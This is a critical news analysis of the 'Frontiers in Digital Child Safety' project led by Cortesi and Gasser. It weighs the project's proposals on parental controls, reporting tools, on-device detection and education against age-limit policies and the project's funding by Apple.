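The project lasted one year and involved more than 40 experts, according to the Technical University of Munich. The TUM Think Tank, the Berkman Klein Center and IKMZ hosted it, and Cortesi and Gasser were co-principal investigators. Members came from UNICEF, the OECD, Stanford and Harvard Medical School, among others. They read existing research before each of three working meetings, then discussed what the research supported. The group published its final report, *Frontiers in Digital Child Safety*, in June 2025. Members did not have to agree on every point, and Cortesi and Gasser took final responsibility for the content.

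The group reviewed existing evidence and ran no trial, so it could not show that any tool works beyond what earlier studies had found. It focused on ages 13 to 17 and warned that its conclusions might not hold for younger children or in other cultures. It did not consult any children directly because, it said, its members' research and daily work already represented children's views. That is a weak substitute in a project that repeatedly urges designers to involve children, and an odd one for Cortesi, who has written guides on how to involve them.

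The *Science* article is a policy argument that presents the group's conclusions from this review. It does not report a new experiment, although a Munich department page calls it a "study". According to Mediaweek, Cortesi and Gasser acknowledged that much of the research comes from Europe and North America, and that the field needs more long-term studies and better access to platforms' data.

### Four approaches

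The group's ideas about trust mostly concern parental controls. In most child safety apps, only a parent turns the filters and limits on or off. The group wanted parents and teenagers to choose settings together, with teenagers gaining control as they mature. It also wanted the software to explain what each setting does. Teenagers have less reason to get around rules they understand and helped choose.

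Research with families on parental controls gives this idea some support. But the group found little research on how children react to protective features, so it borrowed from studies of other warnings, such as those on cigarette packs. It called these proposals "more speculative" than the rest. The group also advised designers to avoid causing guilt or shame, yet some of the borrowed research found that warnings worked best when they provoked fear, guilt or shock.

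Teenagers who run into trouble online often feel too ashamed to tell an adult. Anonymous reporting, a simple form, an immediate reply and the chance to talk to someone of a similar age all make it easier to ask for help. The German service JUUUPORT already offers online counseling by trained teenage and young adult volunteers, and Gasser thinks such services should be standard.

The most useful evidence is a 2023 survey by Thorn, an American child protection nonprofit, which found that during an online sexual interaction, minors were nearly twice as likely to turn to a platform's own tools as to confide in parents or friends. If that is right, a bad reporting tool does real damage. The group also listed ways reporting fails: some "anonymous" systems collect internet addresses that could identify the sender, some schools mishandle tips, and some people file false reports to harass others.

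On-device support is software that detects a risk and responds on the user's own phone, without sending the data to the company. Apple's Communication Safety, for example, already blurs incoming pictures that may contain nudity and displays a prompt, which gives the user a moment to think and a way to get help. The group suggested extending such detection to text and sound, and combining several signals. Software might respond, for instance, if a teenager had many pictures of another user, was sending increasingly heated messages and had just downloaded an app for making fake nudes.

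Companies already use image detection and protective default settings widely, but software that recognizes grooming (an adult winning a child's trust to abuse them) is still largely experimental. Wide use does not prove that a tool protects anyone, and the TUM Think Tank group judged the evidence of effectiveness for many specific on-device tools "very limited, if available at all".

Education probably has the best evidence. The group recommended starting early, with short, frequent lessons, and teaching online safety as part of lessons on bullying, relationships and mental health. It cited a randomized trial of a school curriculum on several forms of abuse, and a review of 24 evaluations of programs to prevent sexual abuse, which found gains in knowledge and protective behavior. But the trial's curriculum was for kindergarten to second grade, far below the project's age range, and neither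 publication was mainly about the internet.

The group paired education with interface design because teenagers also have to understand the safety tools on the screen. It suggested using familiar words, providing a single reporting button, and letting teenagers send a screenshot or recording instead of writing an explanation.

Cortesi herself adds that schools should create their lessons together with pupils. Teachers would admit that pupils may know the tools better than they do, and adults would contribute their values and experience. She told the Technical University of Munich that many young people see a future full of dangers and feel they have no control over their lives. Helping to make the lessons could give them some of that control. The group found research in which children were more receptive to sex and relationship education when they had a say in the curriculum. It also noted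 that teachers have little room in their schedules for online safety, and writing lessons with a class takes longer than handing out finished ones.

### The weight-loss example

Cortesi gave an example of on-device support in the April 2026 interview. A teenager has been looking at a lot of posts about weight loss. The AI detects this and the teenager's interactions with three people who encourage it. It then displays a message pointing out both things and offers three posts with a different perspective, without blocking anything.

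She insisted that the analysis happen only on the device, with nothing passed to the platform's operator. Ideally, the family has already agreed on a "diet plan for the digital world" and chosen which kinds of help to turn on. An older teenager could turn the AI off for three months to have their "own experiences".

False alarms are a serious problem for this design because the same posts might interest an athlete, a pupil with a biology assignment or someone recovering from an eating disorder. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 of every 1,000 teenagers are in real danger from such posts. Software that catches 18 of them but wrongly flags 5% of the others would alert 67 teenagers, 49 of whom are not in danger. A false alarm does little harm, since the teenager only sees three unwanted posts. But the group warned that false alarms lead people to abandon safety features, and then the 18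 lose their protection too.

Another of Cortesi's examples has a more serious downside. If someone who usually interacts only with adults contacts a child, the AI assumes that the person is an adult and displays a warning. The warning could expose a predator, but it could also cast suspicion on an aunt or a sports coach.

Keeping the analysis on the phone addresses the most obvious privacy worry, that the company would build a file on the teenager's eating habits. But the software still has to monitor what the teenager reads and whom they talk to, and a parent who picks up the phone may see the message. Cortesi also did not explain where the three alternative posts would come from. If the phone has to request them from the platform, the request could reveal what the software found. The group recommended that outside experts audit on-device systems, and they would need to check details like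 this.

The off switch respects teenagers' choice and may make them resent the AI less, but it also has a drawback. Someone absorbed in extreme dieting has more reason than most to turn the AI off, and three months is a long time for a person with an eating disorder.

Cortesi conceded that many families lack the time or expertise to make a plan, and said protective default settings were therefore "very important". Her proposal depends heavily on these defaults, but companies may be moving away from them. LSE's *New report signals more work needed in child online safety and privacy* (2026) summarizes research by its Digital Futures for Children centre and the 5Rights Foundation, which found that Meta, Google, TikTok and Snapchat had shifted from protective defaults toward tools such as parental controls. Those tools mostly help children whose parents have time to use them.

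### The case against bans

Cortesi and Gasser's main argument against bans is about trust. Teenagers who feel monitored or excluded hide their problems instead of going to an adult (CORDIS, *Are social media bans the best solution?*, 2026). The Technical University of Munich department's version of the interview, *Better design instead of blanket bans*, adds that restrictions can push children's activity into less visible spaces. A 14-year-old with a secret account can hardly ask a parent for help with what happens on it. A ban also takes away chances to learn, create and take part, and treats children of very different maturity alike. Cortesi pointed out that many young people already know how to bypass the restrictions on their phones.

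Cortesi and Gasser still support regulation. "Legal requirements are indispensable", Gasser said in the same interview. They want the law to require companies to design products suitable for children and demonstrate that they are safe. Cortesi would also ban "clearly harmful features". Gasser welcomed the March 2026 case in which an American jury found Meta and Google liable for intentionally fostering a teenager's addiction, because the case dealt with how platforms are built as well as what people post on them.

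The evidence for the trust argument is indirect, because much of it comes from research on parental controls, where a parent restricts or monitors one child. A national age limit comes from the government and applies to a teenager's classmates too, so the teenager may resent it without feeling that their parents distrust them. It might even spare parents an argument. The project was not designed to find out, and none of its twelve guiding questions was about whether age limits protect children. The TUM Think Tank report criticizes bans and age limits in several places, but its long chapter on the four approaches mostly covers other topics.

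The same report argues that traditional restrictions leave the whole burden on families and leave technology companies largely unaccountable. This is a fair criticism of parental controls, but it describes Australia's law poorly, because that law puts the duty on the platforms.

### The case for age limits

Since December 2025, Australia has required social media platforms to take reasonable steps to stop people under 16 from having accounts. The law does not punish children or parents who get around it. The government reasoned that these services are designed to keep young people on their screens while showing them content that can harm them. Cortesi says much the same about the platforms, but she prefers safer design to a ban.

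By June 2026 the United Kingdom was planning its own social media ban for under-16s. France and Greece were working on age limits of 15, and Germany, where Cortesi now teaches, was considering legislation.

The most careful argument for age limits comes from the child psychiatrist Jörg Fegert and the researcher Maria Melchior, who chaired the European Commission's special panel on child safety online. In *Child safety online*, published in July 2026, they proposed an EU-wide restriction on access for children under 13, with exceptions for education and for supervised use with a parent's consent. Member states could add "precautionary" limits for older teenagers. The restrictions would cover risky services beyond social media, including AI companions.

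Like Cortesi and Gasser, they want protective defaults, limits on features such as infinite scroll, and a requirement that companies prove their products are safe. Their EU-wide limit also stops at the age where the Munich project begins, so it doesn't contradict the project's conclusions about teenagers.

Cortesi and Gasser disagree with Fegert and Melchior mainly about what should happen until the products are safe. Fegert and Melchior would keep children under 13 out until a company has shown that its service is safe, and would let countries do the same with teenagers. Cortesi and Gasser would let teenagers stay while the law forces companies to improve. Their approach avoids cutting anyone off from friends, but it leaves teenagers using flawed products, possibly for years. An age limit gives companies a stronger reason to hurry, since they lose young users until they comply.

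Early results from countries with bans show that most minors have found a way around them, according to Fegert and Melchior, as Cortesi would expect. But some have left risky services and now have more time for sport and for seeing people in person. The two advisers think such habits could spread slowly, and compare age limits to laws against hitting children, which took more than a generation to change attitudes in Germany and Sweden. This is possible but has not yet been shown. Cortesi's main prediction is that teenagers under a ban will become less willing to ask adults for help, which researchers cannot test by counting how many evade it.

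In a 2026 survey by the Commission, 92% of Europeans said that better protection of young people online should be a priority for the EU. People who favor a ban and people who favor safer design could both give that answer.

### Apple's money

Apple funded the project, and the TUM Think Tank also contributed resources. The universities disclose Apple's funding in the Munich press release and on the project page, Berkman Klein Center's *Frontiers in Digital Child Safety*, where they say Apple's financial support made the initiative possible.

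Apple's role in the discussions is less clear. The final report describes Apple technologists as members of the working group but lists nobody with an Apple affiliation among the members. The press release mentions only experts from academia, children's rights organizations and nonprofits.

Apple has an interest in on-device support because it makes safety a feature of the phones Apple sells. The group named Communication Safety as an example and recommended extending it to violent or hateful material and to more ways of communicating. A year later, Apple announced that the feature would cover violent and graphic content, according to TechRadar's *Apple’s new Child Safety features ‘don't get to where the harm is happening’* (2026). There is no evidence that the recommendation led to this. Apple might also prefer redesign to age limits, since Fegert and Melchior count app stores among the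 services that would have to prove they are safe.

On-device support can be a burden for Apple too. In June 2026 the British government gave phone makers three months to find a way to detect and block nude images on children's devices, and threatened them with fines. Richard Pursey, head of the safety software company SafeToNet, complained to TechRadar that Apple's protection works inside Apple's own apps and leaves other developers to build their own protection. Pursey sells a competing product, but his criticism matters for Cortesi's example because a teenager would probably see the weight-loss posts in another company's app. The Munich group had similarly suggested giving the developers of WhatsApp and social media apps access to such detection tools.

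The final report answers concerns about the funding with a disclaimer that its opinions and recommendations are the authors' own and do not reflect Apple's views. It adds that German and Bavarian law and the university's codes of conduct and oversight mechanisms governed the project. These are real safeguards, but the report does not disclose how much Apple paid or whether the company saw drafts.

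The money is probably not the source of Cortesi's opinions. She was arguing for young people's skills and participation long before this project, and a group trying to please Apple would be unlikely to write that the evidence for on-device tools was so limited. The money more plausibly influenced the choice of subject. Three of the twelve guiding questions were about on-device tools, and they asked how to make such tools work well and protect privacy, not whether phones should monitor for these risks at all.
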